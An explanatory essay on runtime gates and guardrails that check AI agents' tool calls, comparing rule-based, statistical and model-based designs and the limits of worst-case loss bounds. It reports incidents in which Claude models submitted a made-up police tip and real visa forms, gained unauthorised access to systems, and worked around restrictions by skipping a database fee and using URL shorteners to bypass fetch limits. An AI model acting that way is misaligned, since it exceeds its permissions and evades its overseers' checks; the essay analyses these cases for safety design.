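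1. It puts the call in a standard form. A model can write the same call with its arguments in a different order or with an empty extra field, and a rule about the payment method has to find that method in the same place every time.
2. It reads the relevant state. The conversation may not mention how the customer paid, or the customer may have lied, so the gate looks up the order in the shop's database.
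3. It evaluates the call. PayPal is neither the original method nor a gift card.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person has decided. Here it blocks the refund.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate of this design. If the policy is missing or a lookup fails, the gate blocks the call or refers it to a person. The tool runs only with a permission tied to that exact call, the version of the policy and the state of the records, so a permission for one refund can't be used for another. On an ordinary workstation, half of the decisions took at most 2.2 milliseconds and 95% took at most 9.6. The gate is fast partly because it doesn't check whether the refund is a good idea.

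Most of the difficulty is in the third step. A gate can evaluate a call with written rules, statistics from earlier runs, or the judgement of another language model.

### Written rules

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for approval. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague also called Bob needs approval.

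The researchers gave a code-writing agent 750 risky tasks in 25 categories and wrote a rule for each category by hand. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the tasks, and the gate flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The figure rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code didn't contain the intended flaw. After a manual review, 58 of the flagged programs, about one in six, were released as harmless. In a test with a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

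The rule writers worked from descriptions of the hazards, so these tests show little about how well the rules work on hazards that nobody has described. When the language model o1 wrote the rules from a tenth of the examples, its rules missed about 13% of the risky code in the rest. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

Many rules concern the order of actions. The shop's agent, for example, must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. Agent-C, the gate that Kamath and colleagues built, keeps a record of every call so far. It adds the proposed call to the record, and a logic solver checks whether the run could still satisfy all the rules. If it can't, the gate discards the call and the model writes another. A rule may also require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. The gate lets the model open the file because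 the model can still close it later. If the model then stops without closing the file, the gate can only report an error, because it can't make the model produce the required call.

The tests used 115 ordinary requests to the shop and 17 improper ones, with a language model playing the customers:

| Model | Gate | Ordinary requests: followed the rules | Ordinary requests: completed within the rules | Improper requests: harmful goal reached |
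|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow by definition from the 100% compliance, because a run counted as harmful only if the agent broke a rule on the way to the harmful goal.

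Agent-C did not reduce the useful work done in the shop, probably because the model gets another try after a refusal. But on a similar set of airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly fewer with Agent-C than with AgentSpec (35.8% against 38.7%). Across both sets, an ordinary task took that model 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no gate.

Kamath and colleagues also prove that no run that ends normally under Agent-C breaks a rule, whatever the model does. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the shop's records during the check. If a human employee refunds the same order at the same moment, the gate may decide using an outdated record.

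The proof also does not check whether the formal rule matches the shop's written policy. The policy allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, but the formal condition in the paper only tests whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". A stricter version would look up the card in the customer's account.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof about the rule itself. Before the agent starts, a language model turns a request such as "refund only to the original method" into a short program and a list of conditions it must meet. The model asks the user about anything ambiguous, and a verifier then checks that the program meets the conditions, much as in the section on proofs. During the run, the program checks each action before it takes effect.

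The program needs inputs, though, and a second language model extracts them from the agent's data. If the order history lists a credit card for this purchase and PayPal for an earlier one, the model might supply PayPal as the original method, and the proved program would then approve the wrong refund. The proof covers the program's logic but not the accuracy of its inputs. Agent-C avoids this error by reading the payment method directly from the database.

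Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against attacks that plant instructions in an agent's input or memory, and on access rules for hospital databases and websites. In the attack tests, they measured how many attacks succeeded and how many of the original tasks the agent still completed.

### A refund that satisfies every rule

What Agent-C bounds is the number of rule violations, at zero. This is a different quantity from the shop's loss.

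Suppose a customer returns a $400 camera and asks for a refund to her credit card. She has confirmed her identity, the order is hers, and she paid with that card, so the call satisfies every rule. But two weeks earlier she disputed the purchase with her bank, and the bank has already taken the $400 back from the shop. The refund pays her a second time. No rule mentions bank disputes, so the gate doesn't check for them, even if the shop records them.

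The shop can add a rule about disputes once somebody has thought of it. Until then, the gate approves double payments even though the guarantee is valid. The rules also don't limit the total loss; that would require a separate spending cap.

### Estimating where a run will lead

A rule that checks only the next call may act late. A robot that puts a metal fork in a microwave has done no damage yet, but it may be about to switch the microwave on. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) estimates how likely a run is to reach a bad state that the designer has listed.

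It first records many runs of the agent and describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts. For the microwave, the facts are whether the fork is inside and whether the power is on, which gives four states, plus one for a finished task. The program counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state, and turns the counts into probabilities. It adds a small amount to every possible move, so that a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The risk in state s is then

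r(s) = the sum, over every next state s′, of P(s′ | s) × r(s′)

where r is 1 in the bad state and 0 once the task has finished without reaching it.

The formula looks like the one for a probabilistic shield, but Pro2Guard assumes that the agent will carry on as it did in the recorded runs, not that it will behave as safely as possible. In the microwave example, the risk is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside with the power off. With a limit of 5%, the gate intervenes at that point. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or tell the model about the risk and let it reconsider.

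Wang and Sun tested this on simulated household tasks that could go wrong:

| Gate | Runs that reached a bad state | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stops at 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Pro2Guard, stops at 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Pro2Guard, asks the model to reconsider at 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Pro2Guard's strictest setting prevented 94% of the bad outcomes but also kept most tasks from being completed. At the 50% setting, it was worse than AgentSpec on both measures. The completed tasks include some in which the robot also reached a bad state.

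In seven driving scenarios, the gate predicted every violation at a 30% threshold, up to 39 seconds ahead. In one scenario, however, the estimated chance of a collision was above 41% in all three driving states that Wang and Sun report, even with a clear road ahead. A 30% threshold would have raised the alarm in any of them, which makes the gate's record less impressive. Each calculation took about 430 milliseconds, but storing the risk of every state in advance cut the delay to between 5 and 29 milliseconds.

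The statistical guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, there is a high probability (say 99%) that the estimated chance of reaching the listed state is within a chosen margin of the true chance. In the paper's example, which has a chain of ten states and a margin of 5 percentage points, a state with 400 recorded moves would need about 1,090. Even then, an estimate of 4% is compatible with a true risk of 9%, which is over the 5% limit in the microwave example.

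The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves like this chain and that future runs come from the same mix of tasks and surroundings as the recorded ones. A new version of the model can break these assumptions, and so can customers who change their behaviour once they learn how the agent works. At best, the gate limits how often a listed event happens. To catch the double refund, the shop would have to list "paid twice" as a bad state and add bank disputes to the facts the chain tracks.

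### Asking a language model

A language model can flag an action that no rule covers. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests this with agents that operate a desktop computer. Its guardrail is a language model that receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The guardrail blocks unrelated and unsafe actions and explains why, and the agent may try again up to twice.

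Of the models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, agreeing with human labels on 79.9% of 324 actions. Its published scores correspond to catching about 70% of the unsafe actions and blocking about 4% of those labeled allowed. On a subset of 58 actions from tasks with a hidden hazard, it was right only half the time.

The researchers built 45 complete tasks of this kind by leaving a normal instruction unchanged and adding something to the computer that the agent should preserve. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains history from other sites. Deleting everything is quick and does what the user asked, but it destroys records the user wanted to keep.

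Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe one, but it also stopped a run that the agent had completed safely without it. With so few changes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The guardrail also adds at least one model call to every action, which usually takes far longer than checking a rule.

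This kind of gate gives no worst-case bound, because no theorem limits how often the model is wrong. Its accuracy on one set of actions also did not carry over to harder ones. It might still catch the double refund if the screen happened to show the bank dispute. Otherwise it would have to flag the refund without any sign of a dispute, and a model that did that would also delay many ordinary refunds.

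Since judgement is expensive and unreliable, a gate can save it for the actions that matter most. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, estimate the probability p that a call is wrong and a score c, from 0 to 1, for how bad a wrong call would be. The score doesn't come from a model's forecast. It comes from information about the tool, such as whether it moves money, scaled by the amount or the number of records involved. The gate then picks the response with the lowest total of

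(share of errors that the response leaves) × p × c + cost of the response

Suppose p is 20% for two calls, an order lookup with c = 0.1 and a refund with c = 0.8. The paper's basic settings give these totals:

| Response | Errors left | Cost of the response | Total for the lookup | Total for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the call directly | 100% | 0 | 0.020 | 0.160 |
| Run an automatic check first | 42% | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.087 |
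| Ask a person | 4% | 0.054 | Not offered | 0.060 |

So the lookup runs directly and the refund goes to a person, although both calls are equally likely to be wrong.

In simulations of 20-step runs, a serious error occurred in 32.8% of runs with no gate, 14.8% with a gate based only on the probability of error, and 7.0% with CASEL. A simpler rule, which ranked actions by p × c and gave the riskiest the strongest available check, lowered this to 5.8% but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. The researchers assumed the share of errors that would remain after each check, including only 4% after human review. That may be optimistic, since a trader at Citigroup overrode hundreds of warnings with one click.

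Serious errors rose to 11.8% when CASEL also had a budget for the total risk in a run, which seems to conflict with the case for running totals. Every version had the same computing budget, and once the risk budget ran out, the gate used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. A cap on dollars doesn't have this problem, because it can block the next payment.

CASEL can also set a threshold for running calls directly that limits their average harm. The limit holds with high probability if the gate has a large sample of past calls that are labelled with the harm they did and come from the same mix as future calls. But a limit on average harm still allows an occasional very large loss, and no such sample exists for new kinds of action.

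### Irreversible steps on the Moon

A gate for a lunar repair robot gives a much stronger guarantee about an agent whose planner is a language model. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, treat the planner as untrusted and classify an action as irreversible if the robot cannot return to the earlier state by itself. Only two of the robot's operations are irreversible: removing a module from a unit while the power is on, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks the item in place.

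The gate lets reversible actions run on the planner's assumptions, since a wrong assumption only causes delay. Before an irreversible action, it must confirm every precondition by measurement or by asking operators on Earth. Neither the inventory record nor the planner's output counts as confirmation. If camera images don't show whether an earlier step worked, the gate marks the result as unknown rather than successful.

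In one mission, a power unit fails and the spare module on record turns out to be unusable. The only good modules are in units that are still running, and removing one requires permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive. The robot requests permission, takes out the failed module while it waits, and removes a good one only after permission arrives. If the gate can't confirm a precondition, the robot ends in a safe hold.

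Huang and colleagues prove that, if the measurements are correct, no irreversible action runs with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the records are. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the gate allowed no hazardous action, while a method that always acted on assumptions took one in 7% of trials. With the gate, the median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a method that confirmed every action's preconditions. In tests with unanticipated faults, the robot completed 20 of 21 runs, while procedures written in advance completed none.

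This works because the designers could write down every action, what it requires and what it changes. The shop could likewise treat refunds as irreversible actions, which wait until the gate has confirmed the customer, the order, the payment method and the absence of a bank dispute. The guarantee would then be as good as that list of preconditions. But suppose the shop's agent also has a tool for sending messages, which accepts any text. Each message is in effect a different action, and nobody can write down in advance the preconditions that would make all of them harmless.

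## Why open-ended consequences defeat a worst-case bound

A message can cause harm only through what its readers do. Suppose the shop's agent is about to email a customer: "Thank you for your order. It will arrive on Tuesday." To calculate the bound B(s, a), the gate needs a disturbance set W that contains everything the customer or anyone else who sees the email might do afterwards.

No law of nature rules out a terrible response. The customer might read the email while driving and hit a cyclist. A thief with access to the customer's account might come for the parcel on Tuesday and injure a neighbour who gets in the way. Both are very unlikely, but one such response in W is enough to determine the worst-case bound.

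Let M be the largest loss that any response in W could cause. Almost any message could provoke that response, so almost every message has a bound close to M. If the gate's limit c is well below M, the gate blocks the thank-you note along with everything else. If c is M or more, the gate allows everything, including an email that lists every customer's password. No useful limit allows the thank-you note and blocks the password email, so the bound is vacuous.

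Staying silent has the same bound, because a customer who hears nothing might also do something terrible. A designer could try to count only the extra harm that the email causes:

the maximum, over every w in W, of L(email, w) − L(no email, w)

This removes harm that would have happened anyway. But W must contain every way the customer might react, including staying at home if no email arrives and reading the email while driving if one does. In that case, the difference is still about M.

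The designer can instead restrict W to three responses: the customer ignores the email, waits at home on Tuesday, or phones to complain. If the worst of these costs the shop $40 in staff time, a gate with a $50 limit can allow the email. The bound is correct, but it covers only those three responses.

Brokers also restrict the disturbance set when they calculate margin from price jumps of up to 15%. But price jumps have a numerical scale, so a broker who doubts the 15% limit can try 20% or 40% and see how quickly the loss grows. Responses to an email have no such scale, and there is no way to widen a list of three responses by 10% or to tell how much worse a fourth would be.

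Weighting the responses by probability avoids the all-or-nothing result but requires a good model of how people behave. The problem would remain even if every program were easy to analyse, so it is separate from undecidability.

### Three actions by one agent

Some actions do have useful bounds, even when the same agent takes them. Consider an agent that works for a small maker of machine parts. One morning it proposes to:

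- open the iron condor described earlier, which can lose at most $350;
- move a robot arm inside a closed cage to pick up a piece of metal;
- submit a form telling the local environmental authority that a neighbouring workshop may be pouring solvent down a drain.

The cage limits the loss much as the options contracts do, so the gate doesn't have to predict the arm's path. If the cage can withstand anything the arm might hit or throw, and opening the door cuts the power, the damage can't exceed the value of what is inside. With a $30,000 arm and $10,000 of tools and parts, the bound is $40,000. That is more than 100 times the bound for the condor, but the company knows the figure and can reduce it by taking things out of the cage.

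| Condition for a valid bound | Iron condor | Arm in the cage | Form to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can list or enclose the outcomes | Yes, as share prices from zero upward | Yes, the cage encloses them | No |
| The disturbance set is bounded and true | Yes, if the contracts settle as expected | Yes, if the cage and door switch work | No |
| Someone can measure the loss | Yes, in dollars | Yes, as replacement cost | Only in part |
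| A fallback exists | Hold until expiry | Cut the power | Ask to withdraw the form, which may not help |
| The computation finishes in time | Yes, with five prices | Yes, with one addition | There is nothing definite to compute |
| The agent acts only through the gate | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the officials don't |

The form fails the first condition because no bounded disturbance set contains all the decisions that might follow and their effects. Officials might file the form, phone the workshop, inspect it or close it. The workshop might lose customers, sue the company or turn out to be innocent. Most of the other failures follow from this first one.

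The form's consequences also have no natural end point. The options expire and the arm comes to rest, but an official could reopen the file in five years. A gate that measured risk only by cost would rank the form as the least risky, because submitting it is free.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In 2026 an AI agent submitted a real form with consequences of this kind. The Philadelphia Police Department has a website that collects tips about open homicide cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the police form and indicated that it might have information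 about an unsolved murder listed on the site.

Claude had made this up. The tip was stored in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The department first learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later. In a statement, the police said that such cases involve grieving families and asked technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

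Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, using a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits on fetching webpages. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

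A gate that examined the form just before Claude submitted it could have had some of the relevant facts, but not others:

| Facts available before submission | Facts that depended on later events |
|---|---|
| The form belonged to a police website | Whether the site would treat the tip as spam |
| Submitting it would send text to people outside Anthropic | Whether a detective would investigate |
| The task was an exercise, and no user had asked to report a crime | Whether an innocent person would come under suspicion |
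| Claude had no witness or evidence behind its claim | Whether the victim's family would hear about it |

A worst-case bound depends on the right-hand column. If W contains everything the police might do, the worst case includes the arrest of an innocent person. A genuine tip from an honest witness has the same worst case, so the bound can't be used to distinguish a false tip from a genuine one. If the designer assumes instead that a detective will spend at most two hours on a doubtful tip, at $60 an hour, the bound is $120. A gate with a $200 limit would then have allowed the false tip.

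The left-hand column contains enough information to refuse the form without predicting anything. For example, a rule that practice tasks may not submit forms to outside websites would have stopped the submission. The rule would also block some harmless searches, but that matters little in an exercise. But somebody would have had to think of the rule before 18 July.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The company says the tools blocked every case in the report, but its staff already knew about those cases, so the result is weaker evidence of what the tools will do on an unfamiliar website.

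The harm stayed small partly because of the spam mark, a precaution outside Anthropic's control.

### Information that can't be recalled

An agent can release information just by reading a webpage. To search a website, it requests an address that often contains the search terms. If a clinic's agent searches a drug company's site for "Maria Lopez, 54, insulin dose", the company receives the patient's name, age and treatment. Anthropic warns in its technical documentation page *web fetch tool* that website publishers may keep anything an agent includes in an address.

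This breaks the condition that a fallback exists. A car that starts a bad manoeuvre can still brake, but the clinic's agent has no action that reliably removes the patient's name from the publisher's records. Refusing the agent's next request doesn't remove it either. The agent can ask for deletion, but the publisher decides whether to comply, and by then other people may have copies.

The gate can check every address and measure exactly how much text leaves the clinic, but the amount of text is a poor measure of the possible harm. A four-digit door code, for example, is far smaller than a holiday photo and may be much more dangerous.

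### Programs and agents that keep acting

An agent may submit every action to the gate and still start a process that runs without further checks. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script that emails every customer with an overdue bill at eight each morning. The gate checks the script once. With 40 overdue bills a day, the script then sends 14,600 emails a year without another check. If a database error marks all 20,000 customers as overdue, the script sends 20,000 false demands in one morning.

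The shop can also send the script's emails through the gate because the script runs on the shop's computer, but it can't do this for copies of a program that other people have installed. After one cybersecurity test in 2026, SecurityWeek reported that 15 third parties had installed a harmful software package published by a Claude model. Requests to other agents cause a similar problem. If the shop's agent tells a supplier's agent to deliver by Friday no matter what, the supplier's agent chooses how, and the shop's gate checks none of that agent's actions.

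An agent may also look for a way around the gate after a refusal. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Rijo recounts one case in which it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. A URL shortener can also get an action past the gate, because a gate that checks only the short address doesn't check the page it redirects to.

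These cases break the condition that the agent can act only through the gate. The bound B(s, a) assumes a known fallback takes over after the approved action, but here a script, another company's agent or an unchecked route takes over.

### Harmless steps that combine

A personal assistant agent might send three ordinary messages in one day. It asks a courier to leave parcels with a neighbour until the 20th, tells a cleaner that the alarm is off for repairs, and gives a gardener the code for the side gate. Each recipient needs the information in their message. Anyone who saw all three messages would know that the house was empty, that the alarm didn't work and how to reach the back door.

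The danger of several disclosed facts isn't the sum of the danger of each, so a gate can't measure it with a running total, as it does with payments. The gate could keep a record of everything the agent has disclosed, but it would have to check the facts in combination. Fifty facts form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and about 10¹⁵ groups of all sizes. As the record grows, the gate soon can't finish the computation in time.

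Even a complete check would cover only what the agent had disclosed. A burglar who has seen the empty driveway may need just one more fact, and the gate has no record of what the burglar has seen. The condition that the disturbance set is true therefore fails too, unless the designer assumes that every reader may already know everything else, in which case almost any fact could be the one a reader is missing.

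*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related danger when several agents work together. A coordinated series of facts can lead an agent to reason its way to a false belief, even though no single message contains an openly malicious instruction. A gate that checked each message for false statements or forbidden commands could let them all through.

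### Harms missing from the specification

The false police tip cost no money, deleted no data and revealed no secrets. A gate that limited only those three harms could have calculated a bound of zero for each, and every bound would have been correct. To limit wasted police time or a family's distress, the specification has to include them and someone has to measure them, and there is no agreed way to measure the harm of giving a family false hope.

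*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like "harm" is necessarily incomplete. A designer can still add each new harm to the specification once someone notices it.

A specification made up of 20 yes-or-no questions about each action can distinguish about a million kinds of action. Two actions may still get the same 20 answers even though only one is harmful. For instance, the message "The funeral is on Friday" helps a relative who knows about the death but is cruel to one who doesn't. A 21st question could separate these two cases, but other pairs of harmful and harmless actions would still get the same answers.

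The best reply is that a gate can work without a complete definition of harm if its condition is strict enough to exclude the harms that matter, even if it also excludes many harmless actions. The condition "the arm stays inside the cage" leaves out almost everything people mean by harm, but it still protects everyone outside the cage. Young's own remedy has the same advantage. He proposes physically enforced safety bounds that don't depend on the state of the software.

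This works for the robot arm because the arm can do all its work inside the cage. It works much less well for messages, because a message is useful only if someone reads it, and the reader's response makes its effects open-ended. Restricting the shop's agent to a dozen approved messages would keep out passwords and invented accusations, but "Your order will arrive on Tuesday" could still help a thief. A physical switch could cut the agent off from the internet, but it couldn't distinguish a true police tip from a false one. Young's argument doesn't rule out gates for narrow tasks, but it is a strong reason to doubt that one specification of harm could work for every form and website.

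Young also proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. As with undecidable properties, a gate can refuse any action it can't check in time.

### Facts unknown at decision time

Anthropic's October report also covers a case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Fortune doesn't name the site, but *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) probably describes the same case in more detail. Agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after practice environments had failed to load. A gate that assumed the agents were still on a practice site would have calculated that submitting the forms could do no harm.

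A similar mistake led to four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests that it thought might have had internet access, but missed some connected runs, including one of the four incidents. The disturbance set was wrong in these cases because it left out every computer outside the supposed simulation.

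Bensalem and colleagues argue that some facts relevant to safety can't be available before an agent starts to act. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., check on the residents and bring water if they need it. Before the robot sets off, a gate can compare the plan with the care home's rules. It can't yet determine whether a clinical procedure will be under way in Room 15 when the robot arrives, or whether a resident will step in front of the robot on the way.

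Their argument compares two afternoons with the same plan, one with a procedure in Room 15 and one without. The gate has the same information before both, so it has to give the same answer. It has three options:

1. It can assume that the room will be free, and sometimes be wrong.
2. It can assume the worst and block most plans, which the paper calls "vacuously conservative".
3. It can use the probability that the room will be free, which isn't a check of the room on that day.

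Bensalem and colleagues conclude that an agent needs three separate checks: one before it acts, one after it observes its surroundings and one while it moves. As an illustration, they assume that these checks fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of runs. In the worst case the failures never overlap and 23% of runs are unsafe, so the checks can guarantee safety in only 77% of runs. They estimate that about 86% would be safe if the earlier checks also removed plans that would cause trouble later. The paper leaves open how to measure such rates for real language-model agents, whose steps depend on one another.

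The obvious reply is that the robot can sense first and decide later, as it does in their design. When it finds that Room 15 is in use, it skips the room and notifies the caregiver. It slows down in a dim corridor and stops when a resident steps out. Worst-case bounds are useful over such short distances. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs only 25 centimetres to stop, whatever happens later. So the argument counts against approving the whole plan once in advance, but not against checking each step as it comes.

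Software agents can do the same. Before a test that is meant to run offline, a program can try to reach an outside website and cancel the test if it connects. This check would probably have revealed the misconfiguration. A gate could also confirm that a visa form is on the practice site before letting an agent submit it.

Another reply is to narrow the task. The design limits the robot to certified conditions, a set of permitted tools and a maximum time before the next checkpoint. This removes some dangers from the disturbance set by keeping the robot away from them, whereas the shop's list of three customer responses left out others that could still happen. But the robot then has to refuse work outside those conditions.

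The paper also goes too far in treating a worst-case bound as nearly useless whenever facts are missing. A trader who opens an iron condor doesn't know next month's share price, but the largest possible loss is still $350. An unknown fact makes a bound useless only if its effect on the loss has no limit.

Neither sensing first nor narrowing the task would have made the effects of the police tip calculable. Sensing can establish facts that already exist, such as whether a website is real, but when Claude submitted the form, no detective had yet decided what to do with it. An agent could ask the police how they would treat such a tip, but the question would itself be a message to the police. Narrowing the task could only have prevented Claude from submitting the form.

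### When refusing also does damage

Refusing an action can also cause harm, though most gates treat refusal as the safe choice. If moved furniture keeps the care robot out of Room 18, a resident may go without water. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, the robot reports the obstacle so the system can make a new plan. That helps only if the new plan or a caregiver arrives in time.

The problem is worse in an emergency. Suppose an agent that manages an apartment building gets a high reading from a gas sensor and wants to call the fire service. If the reading is false and the agent calls, a fire engine might hit someone on the way, or arrive too late at a real fire elsewhere. If the reading is true and the agent stays silent, the building might explode. Both possible losses exceed a strict limit, so the limit rules out both choices. But the gate can't avoid choosing, because refusing the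 call means staying silent, so the condition that a fallback exists isn't met.

A ban on police tips from AI agents would prevent false tips like Claude's, but it would also stop a witness who struggles with written English from having an agent fill in the form. That witness might be the only person who can identify the killer. In Anthropic's exercise there was no witness, so refusing would have done no harm.

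## Limiting losses that cannot be predicted

A shop can't calculate the consequences of its agent's emails, but it can decide how much money the agent may spend, which records it may change and who pays if something goes wrong. These measures mostly work without a forecast, though each covers only some kinds of loss.

### Restricted authority

An agent that can pay only from a $500 account, and can't borrow, can't spend more than $500. But this doesn't limit the harm it can do with that money. For example, it could spend $5 on postage to send a libellous letter.

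*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that attach such limits to a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user who won't be present for a purchase sign the conditions in advance. With Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the payment network also checks the final amount against the user's limits, so the check doesn't depend on the agent. Neither system provides a refund if the agent buys the wrong thing within those limits.

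Narrow permissions limit what an agent can change directly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites coding agents that deleted companies' live databases and wiped users' home directories, each with a single command. An agent without permission to delete or overwrite files can't do this. But if it can read the customer table and send emails, it can still leak the whole table. The shop therefore has to consider permissions together, for example by giving an agent that reads customer data no way to send anything out.

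The shop can also let the agent work on an isolated copy of the table. The original is safe as long as the agent has no route to it. Someone has to test that, as Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity exercises showed. Leaking the copy would do as much harm as leaking the original unless the shop replaces the phone numbers in the copy with invented ones. Once the shop adopts the agent's version, any mistakes in it affect real customers.

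### Steps that someone can undo

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, sorts actions by how far their effects can be undone. Clearing a draft text field is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is compensatable, because a second message can cancel it, although people may already have read the first. Completing a financial settlement is irreversible.

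Preparation can make some destructive actions reversible. In *CoAgent* (2026), tools generally have three parts: one saves whatever an undo would need, one performs the action, and one reverses it. For example, the tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and rows. The system discards this copy once the agent's session is final, and after that the deletion can't be undone. Tools that send external email or make payments have no way to reverse their actions, so the system holds back their calls until every agent ahead in the queue has finished. This ensures that no conflict with those agents can later require an undo.

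For a longer task, a program can prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* (2026) lists two systems for language-model agents that work roughly this way. Such systems are unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability and that rollback of external effects is even rarer.

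*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if a second action exists such that doing both has the same result as doing nothing. Suppose the shop's agent overwrites a customer's phone number. The whole change is on the shop's computer, so if the gate saved the old number, it can restore the row exactly by writing that number back.

If the agent emails the phone number to a stranger, the shop can't undo the change, because it doesn't control the stranger's inbox or memory. A backup doesn't help, because the shop hasn't lost the number. As with the patient's details in the clinic's search, the shop can only ask for deletion. If the secret is a password, the shop can change it to make the old one useless, which isn't possible with a medical diagnosis.

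Even a change to a database row can be fully undone only until someone acts on the wrong value. If a parcel ships while the table holds an incorrect address, restoring the row won't bring the parcel back. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard declaration of how reversible each tool's effects are. The declaration explicitly covers disclosure and includes assumptions about how the tool is deployed.

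### Safe defaults

A gate can replace an irreversible action with a weaker one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* defines an action's safe default as the option that commits the user to the least in the outside world while preserving the action's intent. For example, a payment becomes a draft for approval, and a trade becomes a simulated trade. A contract fixes these pairs in advance so the agent's operator can't later pick the default that makes an action look least risky.

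The runtime then charges each action a toll:

toll = risk of the action − risk of its safe default

The gate starts with a budget and subtracts a cautious estimate of each action's toll. If the budget is $100 and each of three payments has an estimated toll of $40, the first two go through and leave $20, so the gate turns the third into a draft, blocks it or asks a person. If there is at least a 95% chance that no estimate is too low, there is at least the same chance that the true tolls total no more than $100. Splitting a payment into ten parts doesn't reduce the toll within one account and period, but according to the paper, an operator might still avoid charges by spreading actions over several sessions or companies.

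The budget limits estimated risk, so actual losses can be higher. It also requires a forecast, so for an email it has the same problem as a worst-case bound. The safe default of saving a draft avoids this problem because nobody outside the company receives it, but an invoice due today would go unpaid.

### Penalties for large changes

Researchers in reinforcement learning had earlier tried to discourage damage without listing every kind of damage. Their impact measures subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when the agent changes its environment too much.

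Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, based the penalty on the states an agent can still reach:

penalty = the average, over every state s, of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

The baseline is a state chosen for comparison. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from the first state to the second, and 0 if it can't. Suppose a robot can stand in three places in a room with two vases, each either intact or broken. The room has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase it can reach only six, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both it can reach only three, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so after breaking one vase the robot has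 no reason to spare the other.

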